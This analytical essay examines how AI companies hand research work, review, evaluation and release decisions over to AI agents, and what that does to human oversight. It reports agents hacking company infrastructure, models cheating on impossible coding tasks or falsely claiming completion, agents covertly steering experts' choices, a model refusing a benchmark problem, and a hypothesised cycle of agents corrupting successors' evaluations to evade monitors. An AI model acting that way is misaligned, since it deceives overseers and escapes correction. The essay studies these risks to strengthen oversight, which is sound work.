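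The economists' version also lets people change jobs, which the basic form of Amdahl's law leaves out. If a hundred people work on ten tasks and machines take over nine, all hundred can move to the tenth. That would help a lot if the remaining task were reading transcripts, but probably much less if it were choosing a research agenda, because ten times as many people wouldn't make that choice ten times as fast.

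On the question of which task goes first, Jones and Tonetti have firms switch a task to machines when

ψₖ / r ≥ ψₗ / w

where ψₖ and ψₗ are what a machine and a worker produce, and r and w are what each costs. The firm chooses whichever produces more per dollar. This resembles the rule for handing over, but without a separate term for the cost of errors.

When a task switches from people to machines, the two cost the same, so the switch brings no immediate gain. The benefit comes later, because machines keep improving faster than people do. Likewise, a developer that expects the next model to be better could have a reason to hand over a stage when AI is only just good enough.

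Jones and Tonetti assume, for their historical estimates, that the tasks firms automate at any given time are ones where labour is unusually expensive. This fits AI development better if "expensive" refers to the total cost of having people do the work, since filtering a web crawl by hand would be very expensive even at low wages. It fits badly if "expensive" refers to hourly pay, because the best-paid researchers' decisions are being handed over last.

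Their simulations also show that the last tasks to be automated can hold back growth. If the whole American economy automated as fast as its computer industry has, growth would explode only around 2060, when machines took over the last weak links. That date is rough because it rests partly on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks firms had automated in each year. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) makes the same point about research, where a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

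### Which causes the record can separate

The effect of compute per trial is the easiest to isolate. Kernel tuning and architecture search both have a clear score, but search worked at full scale mainly for kernels, where each trial takes little compute. This supports the part of verifier's law that concerns fast checks. A commenter on *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* expects AI to take over tasks that are merely expensive to verify much sooner than those that are hard to verify for other reasons. Cheaper computing would make full-size architectures easier to test, but it wouldn't settle which research agenda matters most.

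Model capability best explains when coding was handed over. Tests, a large supply of code and expensive programmers all existed long before 2025, but models couldn't yet do enough of the work. Capability alone isn't enough for a handover, though. Leike reports that Claude models since Sonnet 3.7 in early 2025 have passed the brainstorming interview that Anthropic's alignment team gives job applicants, but people at the company still set the direction of research.

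The evidence that volume matters more than ease of checking is weaker. Models took over judging whether answers are harmful before they took over writing most research code. Those judgements are numerous, but they are disputed, while code is easier to test. However, judging a short answer is also easier for a model than writing a working program, so capability could explain the order too. The scoring of mathematics doesn't help separate volume from ease of checking, because the answers are both numerous and easy to check.

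Release decisions are harder still to interpret. They are rare, high-stakes and difficult to check, and a senior person or committee is accountable for them. Any of these could explain why people still make them. Deciding how to allocate computing power raises a similar problem. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes it as a matter of bureaucracy and internal politics, and predicts that it will be much harder to automate than coding. Even a model that perfectly predicted the best use of the computers would have to be given the authority to overrule the teams that lost out.

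Companies sometimes hand over rare and costly problems. When Claude repaired Anthropic's crashing training jobs, it could quickly tell whether a change had worked, and an engineer was still responsible for the result. Either the quick feedback or the engineer's responsibility could have made the handover acceptable, but one case isn't enough to tell which did.

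## Review, research direction and release decisions

An engineer could follow Claude's repair of Anthropic's crashing training jobs because it was a single task that took about two hours. Most agent work gets far less attention. Anthropic's agents probably produce at least 50 million transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them.

### From automated flag to human reader

Anthropic monitors this work with two automated systems. One checks each action before the agent carries it out and can block it. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026 and found that this system had blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in all. The other system works afterwards from transcripts, which record what an agent read, wrote and did in one session. It flags around 100,000 transcripts a week. Models then filter and summarize these, and the 50 or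 so with the highest priority go to a person.

Anthropic has not published the total number of transcripts, so outsiders have to infer what share people read. Pistillo and colleagues do this from the flag rate, which is one to two transcripts in every thousand. If 100,000 flags are 0.1% to 0.2% of the total, the total is 50 to 100 million:

| | Transcripts per week | Share of all transcripts |
|---|---|---|
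| Produced by agents | 50–100 million (inferred) | 100% |
| Flagged by the monitor | About 100,000 | 0.1–0.2% |
| Read by a person | About 50 | 0.00005–0.0001% |

The summary of the same paper gives a looser limit for the last figure. It puts human review at less than 0.01% of agent activity, a limit at least a hundred times the share in the table. This limit also covers OpenAI, where monitors escalated between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 coding sessions.

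The estimate assumes that the number of flags and the flag rate come from the same monitor and count the same thing. Pistillo and colleagues say they do, but IT之家 presents the flag rate separately, as a share of agent activity. As a rough check, the approximately 30,000 agents running at any one time in August add up to 5 million agent-hours a week. To produce 50 to 100 million transcripts, each agent would have to finish one every three to six minutes. That is plausible if most transcripts come from agents that do one small job and stop. If a typical transcript covered an hour of work, there would be only about 5 million, and people would read one in 100,000. People read a tiny share either way, and the figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

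Reading so few transcripts could still work if the monitor picks the right ones. If one transcript in a thousand contains misbehaviour, a random sample of fifty would include an example only about 5% of the time, whereas a good monitor could pick fifty that all contain it. The human readers therefore depend heavily on the models that choose and summarize transcripts for them.

Outsiders have tested some of these models. Apollo Research planted failures in real agent sessions to see what Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Codex auto-review would miss. In both systems, a model approves or blocks an agent's individual actions so that a person doesn't have to. Nobody has published a similar test of the human reviewers. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not extensively tested how well its models summarize flagged transcripts or how well people then judge them. OpenAI still has to develop standards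 for how reliable its reviewers should be. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting known flaws and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. US airport security similarly projects fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays.

Human review also takes time. In one OpenAI incident, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. At Anthropic, people almost always review a selected transcript within a week of its creation. At 50 a week, reviewing 5,000 urgent flags from a single incident would take almost two years, though reviewers could presumably work faster in an emergency.

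Outside investigators have the same problem. In August 2026 METR investigated a hacking incident that involved a swarm of OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long. Even if the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, a person reading full time would need more than 30 years to read them all. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR had AI agents do much of the analysis, at a cost of roughly $400,000. METR repeatedly asked OpenAI to raise its usage limit, which went from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. METR acknowledges in its report that the agents it relied on were often unreliable.

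### Designing experiments

Setting a research direction takes what researchers call taste, which includes drawing the right conclusions from results. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models design and interpret experiments once someone else has chosen the problem.

The test has eight problems from AI development, on subjects such as selecting pretraining data and modelling human preferences. The model being tested acts as the researcher and describes its experiments in words. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs them and reports the results, so a model can't do well just by writing better code. The researcher has 40 hours of computing on one H100 GPU and 120 hours overall.

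Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts had the same limits and the same coding agent, which did not know whether it was working for a person or a model. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best attempt became the standard. The result is a ratio:

compute multiplier = GPU-hours the expert needs to reach a score / GPU-hours the model needs to reach it

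If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score and the model takes 20, the model's multiplier is 2. If the model's final score is lower than the expert's, the calculation uses the model's score instead.

GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest of the 20 models, at 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It refused to work on one of the eight problems, but leaving that problem out entirely hardly changed the result. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and has since doubled about every three months.

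The models' final scores show no such acceleration, and have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. One likely reason for the difference is that progress slows towards the end of a run, which makes the multiplier very sensitive to small differences in score. If an expert reaches 95% of their final score in 20 hours and spends another 20 on the last 5%, a model that finishes at 95% after 40 hours has a multiplier of 0.5. A model that matches the expert's final score in the same time has a multiplier of 1.

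Comparing the average of a model's runs with the best expert's attempt puts the models at a disadvantage, but the problems favor them because each comes with a fast and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts had access to the scoring method.

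The strongest experts were also better at telling a real improvement from luck. They began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, by contrast, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

Another Claude model classified 540 of the models' final submissions by originality and found none with a major component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions had one either. Most submissions combined known techniques, possibly because a limit of 40 GPU-hours leaves little room for more original work.

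### Choosing problems

People chose all eight problems in *TasteVal*, so Opus 5.5's result doesn't show that the model could choose good problems. *IdeaTaste* (2026) comes closer to testing this by comparing agents' research proposals with papers that people published in the same area in 2026. It covers four areas, including code generation and automated research. It measures how closely the proposals match the human papers and how varied the proposals are, and compares both figures with the same figures for the human papers.

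Across more than 90,000 proposals, agents fell well short of the human research communities. They were better at finding the general directions people were pursuing than the specific approaches people went on to try. Models did well at detailed experimental design in *TasteVal*, possibly because it rewards any experiment that raises the score, while *IdeaTaste* rewards agreement with what people chose to do. An approach that nobody published could still be good, so *IdeaTaste* is better evidence that models' taste differs from people's than that it is worse.

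### Agents' influence on people's choices

A person can keep the right to choose and still follow an agent's preference. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a 2026 Anthropic paper on how agents affect experts' judgement in research, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin covertly assigned agents an option to favour. According to Pistillo and colleagues, people chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time.

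How much influence that represents depends on how often people would have chosen the same option anyway. If there were two options and the agent favoured one at random, people who ignored the agent would pick that option half the time. A rate of 86% would then mean that agents had changed the result in 36% of all cases, or 72% of the cases that would otherwise have gone the other way. The influence would be smaller if agents tended to favour the option people already preferred.

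In the experiment, agents had an assigned preference that people didn't know about. Researchers who work with the same agent every day may learn which of its recommendations to distrust, or they may start checking it less. Following an agent's advice can be sensible if the advice is good, but it is worrying if people would accept bad advice just as readily.

The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over it. A manager who relies on subordinates to prepare the options tends to approve what they recommend. Similarly, an AI researcher who spends five minutes approving an agent's plan for next month's experiments has formal authority, but has real authority only if they would reject a bad plan. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring this by giving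 decision-makers some deliberately flawed proposals and counting how many they reject.

### Who approves a release

Senior people still make release decisions. Pistillo and colleagues list responsible scaling officers, chief scientists, chief executives, and safety and security committees. They cite Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, whose version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and a 2024 statement of OpenAI's safety practices.

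Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development work. The paper's summary cites this as evidence that companies are increasingly handing over safety assessments and deployment decisions, but it doesn't show that, because people still approve the output of tasks that Claude leads, and the 26% could consist entirely of other kinds of work. According to the body of the paper, the most consequential decisions to go ahead or stop remain under human control.

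Companies have not said clearly which decisions they will always leave to people. In a November 2026 securities filing, Anthropic said it was considering requiring "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents take on more of its research, but it did not say which ones. Models have already taken over some authorization, starting with small, frequent steps. Auto mode and auto-review let them approve routine actions that a person would otherwise have to approve.

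In the summer of 2026, people at OpenAI still decided when to pause training and when to restrict work on a model. On July 20, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. On August 7, early evidence suggested that its Astra model might have hacking abilities that OpenAI's safety framework defines as critical. The company then allowed work on Astra only in more secure environments.

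The restriction had a large effect on Astra but a small one on OpenAI's training as a whole. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%, but researchers found other uses for most of the hardware. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of the computing power in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

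### When the remaining work might pass to models

In autumn 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. The system would be able to run independent research projects. In September 2026 OpenAI kept the date but described a researcher that works under human supervision. The later wording would still allow people to make every important decision. OpenAI can support its claim of strong progress with the research intern, which by its own measurements it delivered on schedule, and with agents' growing success at longer tasks.

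In May 2026, Clark put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, based on trends across many benchmarks. In 2022, leading models had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a skilled person about 30 seconds. By 2026, they had the same success rate on tasks that take 12 hours. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce a paper's results using its code, the best score rose from about 21.5% to 95.5% in 15 months. Much of an AI researcher's work is jobs that take a few hours, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, so Clark thinks AI can now automate most or even all of the engineering.

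Clark is less certain about the rest of research and does not think AI can yet invent radical new ideas. His benchmarks mostly have clear scores, so they provide little evidence about choosing problems and even less about approving releases.

The AI Futures Project expects an earlier date. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predict that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

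A month earlier, Jaffe and Sherburn had put *TasteVal*'s results into the group's forecasting model. That model estimates the probability that improvements in research taste alone could set off accelerating progress, with each generation of AI models producing a better one sooner. The new data raised that probability from 51% to 88% and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that experimental taste improves as quickly in frontier research as it does on eight problems that fit on a single GPU.

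Some evidence from the same study suggests a longer wait. Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. A researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to spend computing power on the experiment. The best models had closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the previous score and the limit set by random variation. At the current rate, models would close 90% of the gap around October 2030.

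Ordinary office work also remains difficult for models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarizes a November 2026 test in which six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted real tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees. A company might still let such a model choose experiments, where a bad choice mostly wastes computing power, but it would have less reason to trust the model with release decisions.

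### Being able to hand over and choosing to

These forecasts are mainly about what models will be able to do. Pistillo and colleagues say that AI companies expect to complete the handover in 2027 or 2028, with no person directing, reviewing or authorizing the work. They cite Clark's forecast and OpenAI's September report, but neither contains a plan for people to give up their authority. Clark forecasts a system that could plausibly build its own successor. OpenAI says it should not pursue rapid recursive self-improvement just because it has good reasons to automate research, and that the choice must depend on preserving human control and on informed democratic decisions.

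Anthropic likewise says that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable. It published its automation figures with the caveat that it would expect them to change if developers coordinated to slow down. A company acting alone has less freedom to slow down, because each remaining human step slows it down more as the rest of the work speeds up. Statements about what a company should do are also weaker than a commitment to keep particular decisions with humans, especially if the company can revise its policy when a competitor moves ahead.

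A company could also hand over these decisions without choosing to. Suppose agents prepare the evidence for every release and recommend whether to go ahead, and the committee agrees 50 times in a row. The agents may have been right each time, or the committee may have stopped forming its own view. The company's policy would list the committee as the decision-maker in both cases. To tell the difference, someone would have to give the committee a recommendation it ought to reject.

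## Which handovers most affect human oversight

A release committee depends on evidence from earlier stages, and people have already handed over much of the work of producing it. Some handovers therefore weaken oversight far more than others. Oversight here means people's ability to see what AI systems are doing, judge it correctly and change it in time. Four questions help to compare the stages:

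- Does the output shape the next model's behaviour?
- Does it shape the evidence by which people judge that model?
- Would an independent check catch an error?
- Can people undo the error?

A badly chosen learning rate usually shows up as a poor loss, and engineers can repeat the run. But a flawed safety-test grader can make a dangerous model look safe, so nobody has a reason to repeat the test.

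The table ranks the stages by how much a handover would affect oversight if AI did nearly all the work and people no longer checked each item. The ranking is a judgement that gives most weight to the question about evidence, because bad evidence can hide errors in every other stage.

| Rank | Stage | Shapes the next model? | Shapes the evidence? | Would an independent check catch an error? | Can people undo it? |
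|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writing, running and grading evaluations | Through the fixes developers make | Directly | Only if the checker has different blind spots | Before release, but often not after |
| 2 | Review of agents' work | By letting flawed code and data through | Directly | Rarely, as people read so few transcripts | Sometimes, but some actions are permanent |
| 3 | Release decisions | Yes, if the model helps build its successor | No | Often only after release | A company can withdraw a hosted model, but not published weights |
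| 4 | Research direction | Broadly but slowly | Determines which risks anyone studies | After months, if at all | Only by losing time |
| 5 | AI feedback | Directly | Yes, if the same judge also grades the tests | Often, with a stronger or different judge | By retraining |
| 6 | Research code | Directly | Yes, where it runs the tests | Sometimes | Usually |
| 7 | Red-teaming | Through the fixes developers make | Directly | Often, as outsiders can attack a released model | Usually, with new safeguards |
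| 8 | Synthetic data | Directly | Little | Not reliably for hidden traits | By retraining |
| 9 | Data filtering | Directly | Little | Often, by training small models | By retraining |
| 10 | Architecture search | Mostly its abilities | Little, unless its reasoning becomes harder to read | Usually | By training a new model |
| 11 | Hyperparameter search | Mostly its abilities | No | Usually | By repeating the run |

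### The case for a different order

Evaluations rank above release decisions because a person with bad evidence decides no better than an agent would. If agents write and grade the tests and wrongly report a low risk, a human committee will probably approve the release. If an agent makes a bad decision from sound evidence, people can at least see the mistake. But they may see it too late if the company has published the weights, so there is a good case for ranking release decisions first.

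Pistillo and colleagues would probably rank both kinds of decision highest. They call the handover of decision-making a "step change" in the risk of losing control. An agent that set the research direction could choose architectures that are hard to monitor, or approve safety experiments that waste resources. Reviewers might find such choices harder to recognise as harmful than bad code. An agent with authority doesn't need to deceive anyone before acting, so this argument is strongest if the agent is deliberately working against the company, whereas bad evidence is dangerous even if every agent means well.

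One can also argue for ranking AI feedback first, because standard evaluations have already failed to distinguish some deliberately misaligned models from ordinary ones. It may therefore be safer to concentrate on training models well than on catching bad ones. But developers would still need evidence that the training had worked.

The lower rankings are easier to justify. Handing over data filtering and synthetic data generation can do serious harm, but it leaves the company's tests intact, so people have a chance to notice the harm.

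### When two checks fail together

Companies often have one AI model check another's work, which helps only if the checker catches what the other model got wrong. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of flawed code changes. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the flaws. If they miss exactly the same changes, both miss 10%, and having two checkers is no better than having one. In general,

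P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is the miss rate of each checker and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they coincide. For 10,000 flawed changes, the results are:

| Correlation ρ | Flaws both miss | Share of one checker's misses that the other also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 370 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 550 | 55% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 100% |

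A less accurate second checker can be the better choice if its misses are less correlated with the first checker's. Suppose a company already has a model that misses 10% of flaws. If it adds a person who misses 30%, independently of the model, 3% of flaws get past both. If it instead adds a second model that also misses 10%, and the two models' misses have a correlation of 0.3, then 3.7% get past both.

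Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar different models' mistakes are. Raw agreement is misleading because accurate models agree often anyway. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An older measure, error consistency, counts only the agreement beyond chance:

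k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models are both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, k is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. When two checkers have the same error rate, k equals ρ, so these models would both miss the same 550 of the 10,000 flaws. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to use the probability a model gives each answer and to treat two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

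Nine models then judged other models' written answers to hard questions without an answer key. Similarity was measured separately, on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the smaller Qwen 41%.

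The correlation between a model's similarity to a judge and the score that judge gave it averaged 0.84 across the nine judges. This is partly because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges and also deserve higher scores. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

Using a judge from another company doesn't fully solve the problem. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. If that trend has continued, models now make more similar errors, while people rely on them more. But the study used multiple-choice tests and models that are now old, and it did not establish that similarity causes the higher scores. It also didn't measure the correlation between a coding agent's errors and those of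 its monitor.

### Safety assessments that nobody can check

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could convince a company that a dangerous model is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Alignment research has to produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal. To justify a release, the estimate has to be both accurate and reassuring.
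2. Making the estimate requires judgements that people get systematically wrong. Researchers can't safely let a powerful model loose to see whether it causes harm, so they use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, and have to decide how much it proves. They also have to combine many results whose errors may be related.
3. The assessment will therefore contain errors that nobody notices, whether people or agents produce it.
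4. Agents' errors will be harder to notice than people's. Training rewards agents for work that looks right to reviewers, so the mistakes that remain are those that reviewers tend to miss. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't, share weights and training data, produce more work to check, and may eventually use arguments that people can't follow.
5. A company can't count on correcting these errors later, because it may discover them only after deploying a misaligned model.
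6. Agents must therefore make these judgements reliably the first time. Training them on human approval isn't enough, because people approve some of the wrong answers.

Combining results is difficult even if each result is stated correctly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a model is safe but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose each paper has a 20% chance of being wrong, and one correct paper would be enough to show that the model is safe. If the errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in 10 million. But if the shared theory has a 5% chance of being false, and all ten papers fail when it is, that chance is at least one in 20.

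The researchers see two ways to train agents for such judgements. One is to train them on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over, but people can't confirm this if they can't judge the harder task. The other is to split a judgement into parts that people can check. Some of those parts would still require difficult judgements, and existing methods don't recombine uncertain answers well when their errors are related.

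The claim that agents' errors are harder to notice than people's has the least direct support. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished a task in 29% of samples. These figures show that agents make serious errors, but the researchers concede that many of them are still fairly easy to catch.

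The lack of safe feedback is also a matter of degree. The incidents of 2026 gave developers evidence about misbehaviour in real use, and developers could repair much of the damage. Learning from incidents becomes unsafe once a single failure could be irreversible. So the argument is more persuasive for much more capable systems than for today's.

### Misalignment that passes to the next model

Bowkis and colleagues leave deliberate sabotage out of their argument, but Pistillo and colleagues make it central to theirs. They describe a "misalignment cycle" in which a misaligned agent helps train its successor and makes it misaligned too, for example by corrupting a reward model or slowing down alignment research. The agent also distorts the successor's evaluations, so the company doesn't notice the misalignment and has the successor work on the next model, with each misaligned model more capable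 than the last.

An independent evaluation could stop a fault from passing from one generation of models to the next, even if the training had been corrupted. If the evaluation has a 50% chance of catching the fault in each generation, the fault has about a 6% chance of getting through four generations unnoticed (0.5⁴). But if the evaluator has the same blind spot every time, a fault that gets past it once will get past it again, and the chance stays at 50%. This is another reason to rank evaluation above the stages that supply training data.

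A model can pass traits on to its successor unintentionally. For example, it might learn to game a flawed reward and then help write the next model's rewards with the same flaw. Subliminal learning can also pass on a trait through apparently unrelated data, mainly when both models start from the same weights.

Pistillo and colleagues present the full cycle as a possibility. They cite attempts by today's agents to hack government websites and outside companies as signs of misalignment, but such hacking is different from corrupting a successor. They also quote Anthropic's warning that misalignment "could compound as the models build their successors".

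### Demand for oversight and capacity for it

However, Chan and colleagues give several reasons why automation can also improve oversight. If agents do the routine coding, researchers have more time for checking. Agents leave detailed records of their work, and companies can monitor them continuously in ways that would be unacceptable for human staff. Better models might make fewer errors than people.

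Whether this is enough depends on how much more there is to oversee. Chan and colleagues distinguish oversight demand, the amount of oversight the work needs, from oversight capacity, the ability to provide it, including staff time, expertise and tools. The oversight gap is the difference between demand and the oversight people achieve, which may be less than their capacity allows.

For example, suppose agents produce 400 code changes a week that need careful review, and reviewers can handle 500. A year later, agents produce 2,000 such changes a week, and reviewers with AI tools can handle 1,500. Review capacity has tripled, but at least 500 changes a week now go without the review they need. If the company saves money by reviewing only 1,000, then 1,000 go without it.

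The need for oversight also rises when each decision matters more. If AI speeds up research, approving the next training run could lead to a much larger jump in ability than it does today. At the same time, people's capacity to provide oversight can fall, because researchers who no longer work directly with the code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. Toner and colleagues accept that people could in principle oversee AI's contributions closely, but they expect faster research to leave less time for review and produce fewer results that people can understand.

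Another reply is that people make mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues agree, noting that human reviewers share biases. Anthropic's earlier checks missed bugs that led to incidents and that its automated reviewer would have caught. Replacing a careless reviewer with a good model could improve oversight, but it is a bad change if the model misses the same things as the agent that wrote the code. The overlap between their errors therefore matters as much as their accuracy.

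### Automating the checkable pieces first

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more optimistic than Bowkis and colleagues because some alignment research is much easier to check than the rest. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research:

- "Number-go-up" research tries to improve a clear measurement, such as a benchmark score.
- "Normal science" produces experiments, testable predictions and proofs that other researchers can check.
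- Conceptual research relies mainly on thinking a problem through, as in philosophy, where people have a weaker record of reaching agreement.

Much alignment research is normal science. Carlsmith proposes automating this part first and using it to improve the methods for evaluating the rest, such as conceptual work. For instance, agents could run thousands of experiments on how models generalise, or on how well people judge work when AI helps them.

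People could remain involved throughout. Carlsmith describes an automated process in which people evaluate the work as it appears and intervene only if they find a problem. People would not slow the research down this way, but they would need enough oversight capacity to find the problems.

Some evidence supports the first step. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tested agents on ten known failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure. Its human comparison group had 28 participants, all with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a paper on the relevant failure. The researchers caution that the results may not apply to open-ended work that is hard to supervise, citing Bowkis and colleagues. They did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

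Carlsmith therefore disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues less about individual experiments than about the final judgement of whether all the evidence is enough to deploy a powerful model. Carlsmith hopes that automated experiments will make that judgement easier to check, while Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody yet has a reliable way to check it. Carlsmith also warns that the plan could fail if agents deliberately sabotage the research or if companies don't allow enough time for it.

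### Safeguards in use and in law

Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce these risks. Companies already use parts of them, mostly by choice:

| Safeguard | In use in late 2026 | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Independent people or models for evaluation | Yes, by agreement with companies | California has a law on certifying evaluators and is considering mandatory testing |
| Planted errors to test reviewers | For some automated monitors, with no published test of the people behind them | No specific requirement for AI companies |
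| Automation levels for each task category | Only partial reporting | A California agency has recommended mandatory reporting |
| Decisions reserved for people | People make the main decisions, but companies have not committed to a clear list | No specific requirement |

Existing laws mostly concern general safety documents. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, require the companies they cover to produce documents such as safety frameworks and transparency reports. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to share safety reports with the EU's AI Office. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that current and proposed rules largely do not require specific information about handovers or outside assessment of them.

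California may go further under proposals that Governor Gavin Newsom released in November, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The proposals would require independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment, and more incident reporting. They would also let the state order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and limit the use of AI that designs its own successors without human input. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

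#### Independent evaluation

This safeguard helps most with the stage ranked first. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. These assessments are voluntary, which limits what evaluators can see and publish. METR's assessment of Anthropic was heavily redacted and, according to Pistillo and colleagues, left out a planned check of how much computing power went to safety.

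According to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Newsom signed a law in September that sets up certification for independent organisations that review AI models. Certification can establish that an evaluator is competent and has no financial conflict of interest, but Goel and colleagues' results suggest that this isn't enough. A legally independent evaluator could still miss the same flaw as the company if it relies on models that make the same mistakes as the company's. An evaluation should therefore include people who read some of the raw evidence, and models that score well but make different mistakes from the company's models.

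#### Planted errors

Tests with planted errors measure overlapping mistakes directly. Suppose a company plants 1,000 flaws and shows all of them to both a monitor and a group of human reviewers. Each misses 100. If their errors were independent, about 10 flaws would get past both. If 37 do, the correlation is 0.3, and the combined check is much weaker than the company would have estimated from the separate scores.

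American regulators already require such tests of clinical laboratories, as they do of airport screeners. The laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator knows but they don't, and they face sanctions if they don't comply.

At an AI company, the results would probably be too favourable, because people and models behave differently when they suspect a test. The planted flaws would also be ones somebody had thought of, whereas Bowkis and colleagues worry most about mistakes that no person would think to look for. As a useful addition, Chan and colleagues propose sampling real work later, recording its defects, and comparing them with how much review the work received.

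#### Reporting by task category

Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report automation levels for every category of task and to flag any line of research that AI leads entirely, because an average can hide it. The ranking suggests that a company where AI leads all the evaluation work is much more worrying than one where it leads a little of the work in every category, even if both report the same average.

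Such reports would show regulators where to look for errors, though the reports alone would not catch them. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could share sensitive figures confidentially with governments or auditors, which would partly answer the objection that disclosure helps competitors.

#### Decisions reserved for people

Pistillo and colleagues want companies to list the decisions they reserve for people. Besides authorising releases and other severe or irreversible steps, these might include deciding which version of a model to develop further. Companies would report every case in which an agent made a reserved decision anyway.

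A list of decisions reserved for people preserves their authority but doesn't stop them from relying on AI's judgement. Chan and colleagues propose asking, after each major decision, whether AI produced the options, analysed the evidence or drafted the memo, and whether people adopted its recommendation largely unchanged. A company that did this would have a record of how its committee's role was changing. It could also allow only people to change the list, so that AI agents couldn't shorten it.
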